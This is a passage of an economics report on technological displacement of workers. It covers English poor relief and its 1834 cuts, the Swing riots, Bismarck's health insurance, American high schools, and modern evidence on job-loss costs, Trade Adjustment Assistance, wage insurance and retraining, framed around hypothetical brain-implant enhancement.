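No one knows whether enhancement would be strongly skill-specific. A device that helped an experienced surveyor do the same surveys faster would preserve the value of the surveyor's existing skills, and older workers could adopt it as easily as younger ones if their doctors agreed. If people needed years of practice from early adulthood to use an implant well, or if employers built new kinds of jobs around it, the adjustment would look more like the one after 1980. Adão and colleagues find that the transition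 is faster when some older workers can retrain, but retraining with an implant might require a second operation as well as a course.

### What slower adoption costs

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, compares a slow and a fast transition that end with machines doing the same amount of work. His model is about AI, but it would apply to enhancement if enhancement displaced workers on a similar scale. Displaced workers have to pass through a retraining system with limited capacity:

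completions per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of people in the system, Z is its capacity and ρ is the rate at which people finish when there is no queue. Completions rise in line with U when it is small but approach the ceiling Z as it grows, so each person waits longer. Some give up and leave the labour force for good, for example by retiring or claiming disability benefits.

In the slow transition, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. In the fast one it takes 4.4 years, which raises peak displacement from 2.6% to almost 9% of the workforce a year. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently rises from 8% to 26%. When an employer displaces one more worker at the peak of the slow transition, it costs the other people who need retraining the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, in present value. The employer doesn't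 pay that cost, so adopting early can be profitable for a firm but harmful overall.

The same model also gives a reason for faster adoption, which brings the productivity gain forward. On Levy Yeyati's accounting, which gives no extra weight to the people who lose, faster adoption is worth the extra losses if the technology eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or 12% if time outside work is given no value. A technology that raised productivity by 20% would exceed both thresholds even though a quarter of displaced workers never returned to work.

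A slow transition also helps less when there is hardly any retraining. As retraining capacity shrinks, the productivity gain needed to justify a fast transition rises from 3.4% to 9.0%. As capacity shrinks further, the required gain falls to 7.6%, because many workers give up even in the slow transition.

Delay harms older people too. At a discount rate of 3%, a ten-year delay removes about a quarter of the present value of a permanent yearly gain. A 55-year-old worker who retires at 65 would lose any gain that would have come through wages. Someone with ALS may not live to use an implant that arrives ten years later.

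A slow decline can be worse for young people than a fast one if the old trade stops hiring long before new work appears, as happened to many granddaughters of hand spinners. After a quick change, employers and schools can at least see which jobs have gone.

Young people can also abandon an old technology before employers have finished with it. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) matched job advertisements with workers' résumés and found that the gap between the skills firms want and the skills workers have is wide when a technology is new, narrows as people learn it, and widens again as it ages. That late shortage might benefit older workers who still know the old systems, but it would be more worrying for people with ageing implants that might need repair.

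## What protected workers in the industrial era?

Slow adoption protected many workers, though nobody planned it for their sake. Governments, parishes and workers also tried to limit the losses. These measures helped people displaced by machines only if they reached those people in time and made them better off. For Britain's hand spinners and hand-loom weavers, parish poor relief was the only large programme that came in time. Parliament cut it in 1834, when many of these workers were still alive.

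### Poor relief before 1834

From 1601, every English parish had to support its poor with a local property tax. At first, most recipients were orphans, widows and old people. By the early 19th century, many were working-age men, especially in the rural south and east, according to a survey by the economic historian Boyer. In 1802–03, 11.4% of people in England and Wales received relief, and spending peaked at 2.7% of GDP in 1818–20.

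When bread was expensive, magistrates across much of southern England guaranteed households a minimum income based on its price and the size of the family. This became known as the Speenhamland system, after the place in Berkshire where magistrates adopted such a scale in May 1795. Many parishes also paid a small weekly sum to labourers with four or more young children, and supported farm workers who had no work in winter.

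Relief was useful to hand spinners because a family did not have to prove that a machine had caused its poverty. Boyer writes that the loss of spinning and other cottage work, along with falling farm wages, helped push many southern families close to subsistence by 1795. Relief replaced part of the lost income, but it probably did less for weavers. In 1831 parishes in Suffolk spent 18.33 shillings per head of population, while those in Lancashire, the centre of cotton weaving, spent 4.42. Fewer families in Lancashire may have needed help because the mills gave women and children other work, but the mills hired few of the men whose trade was collapsing.

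Employers also got some of the money. Large grain farmers controlled many parish governments, and Boyer explains in *Politics and Welfare* that they laid off much of their workforce each winter and let the parish support the men. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers paid part of the bill, although they hired few labourers. A modern government that topped up the pay of unenhanced workers could end up subsidising their employers in much the same way.

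### Did relief hold down wages and stop people moving?

Critics such as Thomas Malthus argued that relief made poverty worse, and a royal commission accepted much of their argument in 1834. They said that if the parish topped up low pay, farmers could offer less and labourers had no reason to work hard. People would stay where there was no work, because only their home parish owed them support. High poor taxes would discourage landowners from improving their land. Malthus added that child allowances encouraged people to marry early and have more children, and that the extra workers would eventually push wages down further.

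In principle, poor relief did weaken the incentive to earn more. In *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?*, Clark and Page (2000) studied 261 rural parishes in 1832–33. In 81 of them, the income guaranteed to a couple with three young children was at least as high as the ordinary farm wage. In Stradbroke, Suffolk, the guarantee was 12.25 shillings a week and the wage was 8. A father there who earned 2 shillings more would have received 2 shillings less from the parish.

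Clark and Page compared land rents before and after the 1834 cuts to see whether poor relief had damaged the rural economy. Tenants paid the poor tax, so they would offer more rent for land where the tax had fallen. If relief merely moved money from landowners to the poor, a £1 cut should have raised rents by £1. Rents should have risen by more than £1 if relief also made labour and land less productive, and by less than £1 if it subsidised farmers' wage bills. The draft found little loss of efficiency, and the published version, *Welfare reform, 1834*, reports no evidence of any of the social costs its critics alleged.

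This is strong evidence that relief did not ruin farming. It is less conclusive about wages, because a subsidy to farmers would have raised rents while a loss of effort would have lowered them, and the two effects could have partly offset each other.

The claim about movement is also weaker than it sounds. Under the settlement laws a parish could send newcomers back to their home parish, but from 1795 only if they applied for relief. Boyer finds that parishes used these powers selectively, mainly against single women, older workers and men with large families. Many displaced spinners and weavers belonged to one of these groups, so the rules may have hindered them more than they hindered workers in general. But parishes also supported outsiders. *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) reports that in 1803 more than 16% of the people on relief outside London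 did not belong to the parish that was paying.

Malthus's point about population has more support. Greif and Iyigun studied 39 English counties and found that more relief was associated with slower population growth until some point between the 1780s and 1820s, and with faster growth after that. If relief increased the number of workers, it may have held down wages a generation later. Historians still disagree, and several studies have concluded that Malthus was wrong.

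### What happened when Parliament cut relief

The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into larger unions and aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help. Officials deliberately made life there worse than that of the poorest independent labourer. Real spending on poor relief per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841. But enforcement was uneven, and around 1850 many towns still supported unemployed men in their own homes.

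The cuts were also uneven. In Clark and Page's sample of 1,873 parishes and townships, those that had spent more than £0.60 per head cut this from £0.97 to £0.68 on average, while spending in the others barely changed. Researchers can therefore compare places that lost a lot of relief with places that lost little.

Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues, in *The New Poor Law and the health of the population*, estimate that a 10% cut in poor relief raised deaths in early childhood by 1.5 to 2%. This implies that the cuts as a whole raised deaths at those ages by 8 to 10% and lowered rural life expectancy at birth by 2 to 4%. King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025) explains that the data cover more than 7,700 rural parishes and that the loss of family allowances was a key factor. Large families would have had less to eat, and hungry children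 are more likely to die of infections.

Theft increased too. Melander and Miotto (2023), in *Welfare Cuts and Crime*, compared 52 English and Welsh counties between 1820 and 1842 and estimate that the cuts led to about 2,700 additional non-violent property crimes a year, such as larceny and poaching, an increase of 17.2%. The effect was strongest in winter, when farm work was scarce. The figures count criminal charges because nobody recorded all known offences at the time, but the winter pattern makes it likely that people were stealing out of need.

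Both studies cover the rural poor in general and can't separate families displaced by machines from the rest. They still provide the best evidence that relief had protected people, because places that lost more of it did worse than similar places that lost less.

### Threshing machines and riots

Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. By the end of the year, the rioters, who used the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing, had burned farm property and attacked 514 threshing machines. Threshing, which loosens grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could do the work of about five.

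*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to locate machines. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying machines, which would distort this comparison, so the study also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers mostly grew on lighter soils. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had not had more unrest in earlier decades. The machines therefore probably helped cause the riots.

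The soil-based estimate of more than six extra riots per machine is far too high to take literally. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. If advertisements missed the same proportion everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine in use, which is still large.

Other jobs nearby seem to have reduced workers' anger at the machines. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive, but it fits the experience of the young women who found office work when telephone exchanges switched to dial.

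Poor relief did not prevent the riots. Sussex, one of the centres of unrest, spent 19.33 shillings per head on relief in 1831, more than any of the other 14 counties for which Boyer gives figures. This is weak evidence that relief was useless, since the poorest places both needed the most relief and had the most reason to riot.

Greif and Iyigun tested the connection between poor relief and unrest over a longer period, using food riots. Before 1815, counties with more relief had fewer riots. An increase of one standard deviation in relief per head was associated with nearly 60% fewer. After 1815 the relationship reversed, and over the whole period it is not statistically significant after controlling for changes that affected every county at the same time. Relief did not reduce protests over land and enclosure. It may well have calmed hungry people in the 18th century, but there is little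 evidence that it made workers more willing to accept machines.

Rioting may have protected some jobs. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. Caprettini and Voth left this result out of the published abstract, so it needs confirmation. Even if rioting did cause a delay, the workers faced severe punishment. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, although the government commuted most of them.

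### Weavers' petitions and union law

Cotton weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and in 1808 the House of Commons turned them down. Thousands protested in Manchester and went on strike. Further petitions failed in 1811, and in 1813 Parliament repealed an Elizabethan law that had allowed magistrates to set wages. A last attempt, after long committee hearings on the weavers' distress, failed in 1835.

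Nobody can say how a minimum wage would have worked, but its effect would have depended heavily on timing. Before 1815, when newcomers were still driving down pay, it might have kept some of them out of the trade, if officials could have enforced it in tens of thousands of cottages. By the 1830s it would have raised the price of handmade cloth and given merchants another reason to buy from the mills. It would have raised the earnings of weavers who kept their work, but caused others to lose theirs sooner.

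The weavers could not legally bargain together either. Parliament banned unions in 1799 and 1800, and most of the fall in the weavers' pay came before it lifted the ban in 1824. It restricted strikes again in 1825. Unions got secure legal protection for their funds only in 1871, and for peaceful picketing only in 1875. A strike by hand weavers could do little harm to a merchant who could buy machine-made cloth.

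Unions were more useful as insurers. Like friendly societies, clubs whose members paid into a common fund, they supported people who were ill or injured, and some also paid unemployment benefit. Boyer notes that few members ever had to ask for poor relief. But this partly reflects who joined. Greif and Iyigun describe the typical member of a friendly society around 1800 as a skilled worker, such as a baker, carpenter or tailor. A spinner with irregular earnings would have struggled to keep up the payments.

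### Factory Acts and emigration

The Factory Acts covered people who worked with the new machines but not those the machines had displaced, such as hand-loom weavers working at home. In 1833 Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and appointed inspectors. In 1847 it set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers.

It is also uncertain how much the Acts helped children. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour in the mills was already falling because of better machines and rising family incomes, and that the law mainly sped up the decline. Even so, children benefited from spending a few years less in a mill. Parents bore the immediate cost, since large families had often relied on their children's wages.

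Emigration allowed some workers to leave a collapsing trade. In 1820 and 1821 the government helped roughly 3,000 people from the weaving districts around Glasgow settle in what is now Ontario, a very small number compared with the total number of hand-loom weavers. After 1834 parishes could also use poor-tax money to send people abroad, though only a small minority of paupers went. Older weavers in debt could seldom pay for the voyage, and emigrants tended to be younger and more willing to take risks than those who stayed. Even if emigrants prospered, that would not show that the average weaver would have done so.

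### Health insurance in Germany

In 1884 Germany introduced the world's first large system of compulsory health insurance. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck hoped it would draw workers away from the socialists. Contributions averaged 1.5% of wages, of which workers paid two-thirds and employers one-third. A sick worker received free treatment and medicine, and at least half the average local wage for up to 13 weeks. The insured share of Prussia's population rose from 3% before the law to 8% in 1885 and about 15% by 1900.

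*Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) compares blue-collar workers, who had to join the insurance scheme, with public servants, who did not. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends before 1884, but afterwards they fell faster among blue-collar families. The paper attributes a 6.2 to 11.4% reduction in blue-collar mortality by 1900 to the insurance, or 24 to 45% of the group's total decline.

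These death rates are partly estimates, because occupational censuses took place only in 1882, 1895 and 1907 and the researchers had to fill in the years between. Healthy young migrants moving into factory work could also have lowered the blue-collar rate. To address this, Bauernschuster and colleagues compared counties by how many blue-collar workers they had before the law. By that comparison, insurance prevented 0.83 deaths a year per 1,000 people in the average county.

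The two results are consistent. About 15% of the population was eligible for insurance, and another 25% were relatives who might have benefited. If they received the entire benefit, their death rate fell by about 2 per 1,000. Prussia's overall rate was 27 per 1,000 in 1885, so this is a fall of nearly 8%, which is within the range of the first estimate.

Doctors seem to have mattered more than sick pay. Deaths from tuberculosis fell sharply, although there was no cure until the 1940s, and the effect was larger in counties with more university-trained doctors. Mortality fell more where insurance funds spent more on treatment, but not where they spent more on sick pay. Bauernschuster and colleagues think that doctors taught working-class families how to avoid infection. Before the insurance, one visit to a doctor could cost a worker 60 to 70% of a week's wage. People with brain implants may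 also need guaranteed access to specialists more than cash, as users of the Argus II found when they lost that access.

German insurance did little for people whose trades had disappeared. It covered illness but not unemployment, and it excluded the self-employed, day labourers, farmers and domestic servants. It also came 40 years after the revolt of the Silesian hand weavers. Britain did not introduce national unemployment insurance until 1911, and the scheme at first covered only a few industries.

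### American high schools

Between 1910 and 1940, American towns and school districts built free high schools on a scale no other country matched. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz calculate that enrolment rose from 18% to 71% of young people of high-school age, and graduation from 9% to 51%. In *The Race Between Education and Technology* (2008), they describe pay differences as the outcome of a race between new technology, which raises the demand for educated workers, and schools, which raise the supply. When supply grows faster, the extra pay for education shrinks.

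Over the first few decades, the pay advantage of educated workers shrank as schooling expanded. In Iowa in 1915, each additional year of high school went with about 12% more pay for young men. Some of that difference probably reflects ability or family background, but it was large enough to make staying at school attractive. Nationally, college graduates earned about 90% more than high-school graduates in 1915 and about 65% more in 1940. The gap never closed, and Schneider and Vipond stress that educated workers still earn more after a century of expanding schools.

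Adults who were already working gained much less from the spread of high schools than young people did. In 1940 only about a quarter of Americans aged 25 or over had finished high school. Older workers paid taxes for the schools, and older clerks faced new competition from graduates. Labourers may have gained a little, because fewer teenagers competed with them for unskilled jobs. Many high schools taught typing and bookkeeping, which may help explain why young women found office work when AT&T stopped hiring operators. An operator who lost her job at 35 had usually left school long before these courses became common.

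### Which measures helped whom

| Measure | Whom it mainly reached | Timing for displaced workers | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor relief before 1834 | Poor families, mostly in the rural south | In time | Good for children, indirect for displaced adults |
| German health insurance | Industrial workers and their families | Too late for most hand trades | Good |
| American high schools | Teenagers | Too late for adults | Good for those who attended |
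| Factory Acts | Women and children in mills | Not aimed at them | Disputed |
| Legal unions | Mostly skilled workers | Too late for the weavers | Weak |
| Emigration | Younger people who could pay or get help | In time for a few | Weak |
| Minimum wage for weavers | Nobody | Never introduced | None |

Only poor relief clearly helped displaced workers. It kept many families fed, but it did not restore a lost trade or lead to a new one. Unions and friendly societies helped some members through a bad period, but mostly those whose skills were still in demand.

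Several protections helped workers' children. High schools did the most to raise young people's earnings. German health insurance helped children and also saved the lives of working adults, though machines had put few of those adults out of work. The Factory Acts probably helped children too, but the evidence is weaker. Poor relief helped both workers and their children, and young children suffered most when Parliament cut it.

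The effect a minimum wage would have had is unknown because it was never tried. The effect of legal unions on displaced workers is also unknown, because nobody has separated it from the general rise in wages after 1840. Emigration may have been the best choice for a young weaver in 1820, but too few weavers emigrated to improve conditions for those who stayed.

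## How much do displaced workers lose today, and which programmes reduce the loss?

Long-serving American workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff typically earn 15 to 25% less a year for the rest of their working lives. Economists have measured losses like these using tax and social insurance records, which now cover most workers' earnings. A few programmes have reduced the losses, but each reached only a small share of the people who could have used it.

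### Measuring the loss

Comparing a worker's pay before and after a layoff can mislead, because the pay would probably have changed anyway. Economists therefore compare displaced workers with similar workers who kept their jobs:

loss = (change in pay of workers who stayed) − (change in pay of displaced workers)

Suppose displaced workers and workers who kept their jobs all earn $50,000 at first. Six years later, those who stayed earn $54,000 and the displaced workers earn $40,500. The displaced workers' loss is $13,500 a year, or 25% of the $54,000 they would have earned. Studies usually focus on mass layoffs, because a manager who dismisses one person may have picked the least productive worker.

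Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* that displaced workers in Pennsylvania had long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. According to *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), the workers had left declining firms between 1980 and 1986 and had been there since at least 1974. Losses varied little with age or sex, and more with the local job market and the worker's old industry. Pay began to fall before the job ended, so a study that starts with the last year of employment will miss part of the loss.

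The 25% figure may be somewhat too high because it comes from comparing displaced workers with people who kept the same job throughout the study. Some of the displaced workers would have lost or left their jobs later anyway.

A layoff costs workers much more in a recession. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up men's earnings losses over 20 years, discounted at 5% a year. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. These totals are equivalent to steady losses of about 11% and 22% a year. The Pennsylvania estimate is close to 22%, which makes sense because unemployment was very high in the early 1980s.

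The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, estimates that a typical long-serving worker who is displaced loses about $220,000 by retirement. Workers who find similar work lose less, and those who have to change industry or occupation lose much more.

### Why pay doesn't recover

Losing an employer that paid unusually well seems to explain only a small part of displaced workers' losses. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury studied workers who lost their jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession. Earnings fell mainly because hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover. But 70% of the workers moved to employers that were generally at least as generous as the old one, and the loss of a generous employer explained only 17% of the fall. In Pennsylvania, too, Jacobson and colleagues found substantial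 losses among people who got jobs at similar firms. Workers seem to lose something specific to the old job, perhaps years of knowledge about the firm's products and customers that no other employer will pay for.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to measure how the skills each occupation required had changed. Someone who loses a job may find that employers in the same occupation now want skills they don't have, and so move to an occupation that still uses their old skills but pays less. The result came mainly from people who left the occupations most exposed to new technology. The 45% can't simply be added to the 17%, because the two figures come from different ways of dividing up the loss.

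A technology can also harm existing workers when it makes their occupation more productive. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues) compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate labour-saving technologies from labour-augmenting ones. Labour-saving technologies predicted lower earnings and more job loss for workers of every kind. Labour-augmenting technologies raised employment and total pay in an occupation, but predicted losses for its older or highly paid workers. Cognitive enhancement would be labour-augmenting as long as employers still needed a person to do the job, so it could expand an occupation while harming some of its most experienced workers.

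### Why a declining occupation costs less than a mass layoff

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and found much smaller losses. Workers whose occupations declined lost, on average, no more than 2 to 5% of their total earnings over the period, compared with similar workers in other occupations. They earned less while employed, worked fewer years, and spent more time in unemployment and retraining. Edin and colleagues used old forecasts of employment in each occupation to isolate declines that workers could not have foreseen.

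If the Swedish losses of 2 to 5% a year were spread evenly over 20 years, they would equal 0.25 to 0.6 years of earnings at a 5% discount rate, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 years for American men in mass layoffs.

Much of the gap between the American and Swedish estimates comes from whom the studies count. The American studies count only people who lost their jobs, while the Swedish study counts everyone who was in the occupation at the start, including people who kept their jobs until retirement or left for something better. If one worker in five were displaced and lost 15%, and the other four lost nothing, the average loss would be 3%, even though the displaced worker's loss was as large as in some American studies.

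A slow decline also gives people time to look for another job while they still have one. They can move when a good opening appears, often within the same firm, where their knowledge of the business is still useful. After a mass layoff, hundreds of people with similar skills may look for work in the same town in the same month. Sweden's support for unemployed people may have helped as well, so American workers might have lost more from the same decline.

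In Sweden, workers who were already among the lowest paid in their occupation lost considerably more than the rest. If brain implants slowly reduced the number of accountancy jobs, for example, the average loss among accountants might be modest while the lowest-paid accountants suffered large losses. If a bank dismissed half its accountants in one year, their losses would be closer to the American ones.

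### Children of displaced workers

Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens (2008), in *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement*, compared the sons of Canadian men who lost their jobs when a firm closed with the sons of similar men who did not. Using records on more than 39,000 father-son pairs from 1978 to 1999, they found that the displaced men's sons earned about 9% less a year as adults and were more likely to claim unemployment insurance and social assistance. A firm's closure affects good and bad workers alike, so differences between the fathers are unlikely to explain the result.

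Sons from the poorest families accounted for the effect. This suggests that a family's savings or a second income may protect children, though the study can't show which. The losses from a transition can also continue into a generation that never worked in the old trade. Evaluations of programmes for displaced workers usually measure the workers' own earnings, so they would miss any benefit to the children.

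### Trade Adjustment Assistance

From 1962 to 2022, the US government ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for workers who had lost their jobs because of imports. In later years it mainly offered free retraining and up to three years of extended unemployment payments, which most recipients could keep only if they trained. To qualify, workers or their representatives had to persuade the Department of Labor that foreign competition had caused the layoff.

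Evaluations of TAA have reached opposite conclusions. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with other unemployed workers. Participants fell behind while they trained and had almost caught up after four years, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). The evaluation put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. But four years may be too short to judge retraining, many participants looked for work during the Great Recession, and they may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

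Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a way around the last problem. The Department of Labor assigned each petition to an investigator more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Workers whose case went to a lenient investigator were therefore more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. The effect of approval is then

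effect = (difference in later earnings) / (difference in approval rates)

For example, suppose lenient investigators approve 80% of petitions and strict ones approve 60%. If workers assigned to lenient investigators later earn $1,000 more on average than those assigned to strict ones, the effect of approval is $1,000 / 0.2, or $5,000. The method measures the benefit only for borderline cases, because all investigators would approve the clearest petitions.

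Hyman found that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up roughly $10,000 in income during training. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better job markets. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short. Hyman's design is more convincing than a comparison with other unemployed people, and the two results conflict less than they seem to, because a programme that leaves people only slightly ahead after four years could still look successful after ten.

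TAA's greatest weakness was how few people it reached. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Workers also could not rely on the programme. Officials rejected the first 26 applications and did not approve any until November 1969, seven years after the programme began. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% in 1981 and 1982 under President Reagan. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers whose cases officials had approved before then.

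Unions called TAA "burial insurance" because they would rather have kept the jobs. Leibenluft reports that politicians used it as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the layoffs. Employers who wanted to adopt implants quickly could use a retraining fund for workers displaced by enhancement as a similar excuse.

### How wage insurance works

TAA also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over. It topped up their pay if they took a new job that paid less than the old one, and it didn't require them to retrain. Under the permanent version, which began in 2009, the payment was

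annual payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

Payments could last up to two years. For most of the programme's life they could not exceed $10,000 in total, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get half the difference, or $5,000 a year, bringing their income to $45,000 before tax.

| New pay (old pay $50,000) | Payment in year 1 | Payment in year 2 | Share of the two-year loss covered |
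|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | 50% |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $0 | 25% |

The figures in the table are for a worker who finds a job soon after the layoff. The two-year payment period began when the worker found a job or ran out of ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever came first. In most states those benefits lasted 26 weeks, so someone who took a year to find work could get payments for only about 18 months.

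This gives people a reason to take a lower-paid job sooner, because a worker who turns down the $40,000 job to keep looking also gives up the $5,000. Unemployment benefits have the opposite effect because they stop when a person starts work.

### Did wage insurance help?

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. The two groups should be nearly identical except that only the older one could claim wage insurance straight away. The study covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

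American disability insurance also becomes easier to qualify for at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To account for this, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers whose TAA petitions the government had rejected. Two years after the layoff, employment among these workers was 7.7 percentage points lower just above age 50 than just below it. Among workers with approved petitions, it was 8.8 points higher. The difference, 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance on employment two years after the layoff.

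Nearly half of that estimate depends on the assumption that approved workers would otherwise have left work at 50 at the same rate as rejected ones. The assumption is reasonable because the two groups had similar characteristics, but the 8.8-point figure is a safer minimum.

Over four years, workers eligible for wage insurance earned about $18,000 more than workers just too young to qualify, not counting the insurance payments. This was a gain of 26% over the $68,630 that the younger workers earned. Most of the gain came from getting back to work sooner. The new jobs paid about as much as the jobs that ineligible workers found, and there was no sign that the employers or industries were worse. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry, although supporters of wage insurance had hoped it would move people out of declining industries and into growing ones.

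The wage insurance programme probably paid for itself. At the tax rates Hyman and colleagues use, $18,000 in extra earnings brings in about $4,900 in income and payroll tax. Eligible workers also found their first new job about three months earlier. If they would have drawn unemployment benefits for those months, the government saved about another $4,000 after tax. The average claimant received about $5,600 in wage insurance, and many eligible workers received nothing because they never took a lower-paid job or never applied. This rough estimate leaves out administrative costs, but the full calculation includes them and gives the same result.

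Small details in the rules can keep take-up of such a programme low. A Canadian trial paid 75% of the lost wage but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. Germany required workers to apply before they started a new job, and participation stayed low even after researchers told people about the scheme. The American pilot that ran before 2009 also had a 26-week deadline and few claimants. In the later study, more than 40% of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks to find it.

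However, wage insurance replaces little of a long-term loss. A 50-year-old who earns $10,000 a year less until 65 loses $150,000, and the programme paid at most $10,000. It helped workers mainly by increasing the number of months they worked.

### Training for particular industries

General training programmes for American adults have a mixed record, but sector-based programmes have done better. They choose an industry with well-paid vacancies, such as health care or information technology, and work with local employers to identify the skills needed. They then select applicants, train them for a recognised qualification and help them find a job.

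*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations covering 6,465 participants. Each randomly offered places to some of the suitable applicants and turned the others away. Those offered places earned 14 to 38% more than those turned away in the year after training. In the three evaluations with longer follow-ups, they still earned 12 to 34% more in the last year measured, five to eleven years after they applied.

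The programmes raised earnings mostly by getting people into better-paid jobs rather than by getting more people into work. WorkAdvance, which ran in New York City, Tulsa and north-east Ohio, more than doubled the share of people working in its target industries. It cost about $5,200 to $6,700 per person and raised earnings by about 12%, at the lower end of the range. Employers may provide too little of this training themselves because a rival can hire the worker once trained.

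Year Up had a larger effect and cost far more. It gives low-income people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes followed by a six-month internship, often at a large company. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026) puts the earnings gain in the seventh year at $8,251, or 30%, with no sign that it was shrinking. The programme cost $28,290 per participant, and employers of the interns paid 59% of that. Counting only the first seven years, the benefit to society exceeded the cost by $33,884 per participant.

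A randomised trial of the Professional Training Corps, a version of Year Up with major changes to cut costs, found no effect on earnings or college enrolment after three years. St. Nick's Alliance, one of the four organisations that ran WorkAdvance, also had little effect on earnings in the second year, although it used the same basic model as the others. The results of sector-based training evidently depend a good deal on who runs it and how much they spend.

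These trials also only partly concern displaced workers. Most participants were poor and had no college degree, and many had never had a good job. They had to show that they were motivated and could pass basic tests. A surveyor who lost a job to enhanced rivals after 25 years would bring more experience to a course, but would probably hope for a wage that few entry-level jobs pay.

### Job-search support and retraining in Denmark

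Danish firms can dismiss workers fairly easily, but the state pays generous unemployment benefits and requires recipients to take part in job-search support or training. In the winter of 2005–06, two Danish counties randomly assigned some newly unemployed people to a more intensive programme. It began with a two-week job-search course, followed by frequent meetings with a caseworker. Anyone still unemployed after about four months had to join a longer work or training scheme.

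Graversen and van Ours (2008) found in *How to Help Unemployed Find Jobs Quickly* that a compulsory programme for unemployed people reduced the median time out of work from 14 weeks to 11.5. Some people may have found a job quickly to avoid the programme, in which case its meetings explain less of the reduction. American evidence on displaced workers also favours help with job search, which is cheap and has raised both employment and earnings.

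There is also some evidence that retraining helps in Denmark. In *What Works for the Unemployed?*, Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023) used differences between caseworkers much as Hyman used differences between TAA investigators. They found that classroom training raised employment two years after people lost their jobs. Simply comparing people who took courses with people who didn't would have missed this, because those whom caseworkers send on courses tend to have worse prospects already.

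### What helps older workers

| Programme | Participants | Best estimate of the benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAA retraining | Adults who lost jobs to imports | About $50,000 over ten years | About $20,700 per TAA participant in 2021 |
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers aged 50 or over | About $18,000 over four years | Probably none after taxes and savings |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults | About 12% higher earnings | $5,200 to $6,700 |
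| Year Up | Low-income people aged 18 to 24 | 30% higher earnings in year seven | $28,290 |
| Danish job-search programme | Newly unemployed people | Median unemployment 2.5 weeks shorter | Low per person |

Of these, wage insurance has the best evidence for older workers. Hyman and colleagues cite research finding that older people gain less from training and similar programmes. Older people also have fewer years to benefit. Someone who gives up $10,000 to retrain at 60 and retires at 65 may barely recover the cost, while a 35-year-old has decades to do so.

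The comparison at age 50 can't show how well wage insurance would work at 60, when disability benefits or early retirement may look more attractive than any new job. It also can't show whether younger workers would respond the same way. Hyman and colleagues think younger workers might be more willing to use the payments to start again in a new industry.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found in data from Virginia that wage insurance and Trade Adjustment Assistance training may have similar long-run effects on employment and pay. If so, a 55-year-old who doesn't want to return to a classroom would lose little by taking wage insurance instead. Help with job search would also suit this worker, since it takes weeks rather than years.

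### Would small programmes work at scale?

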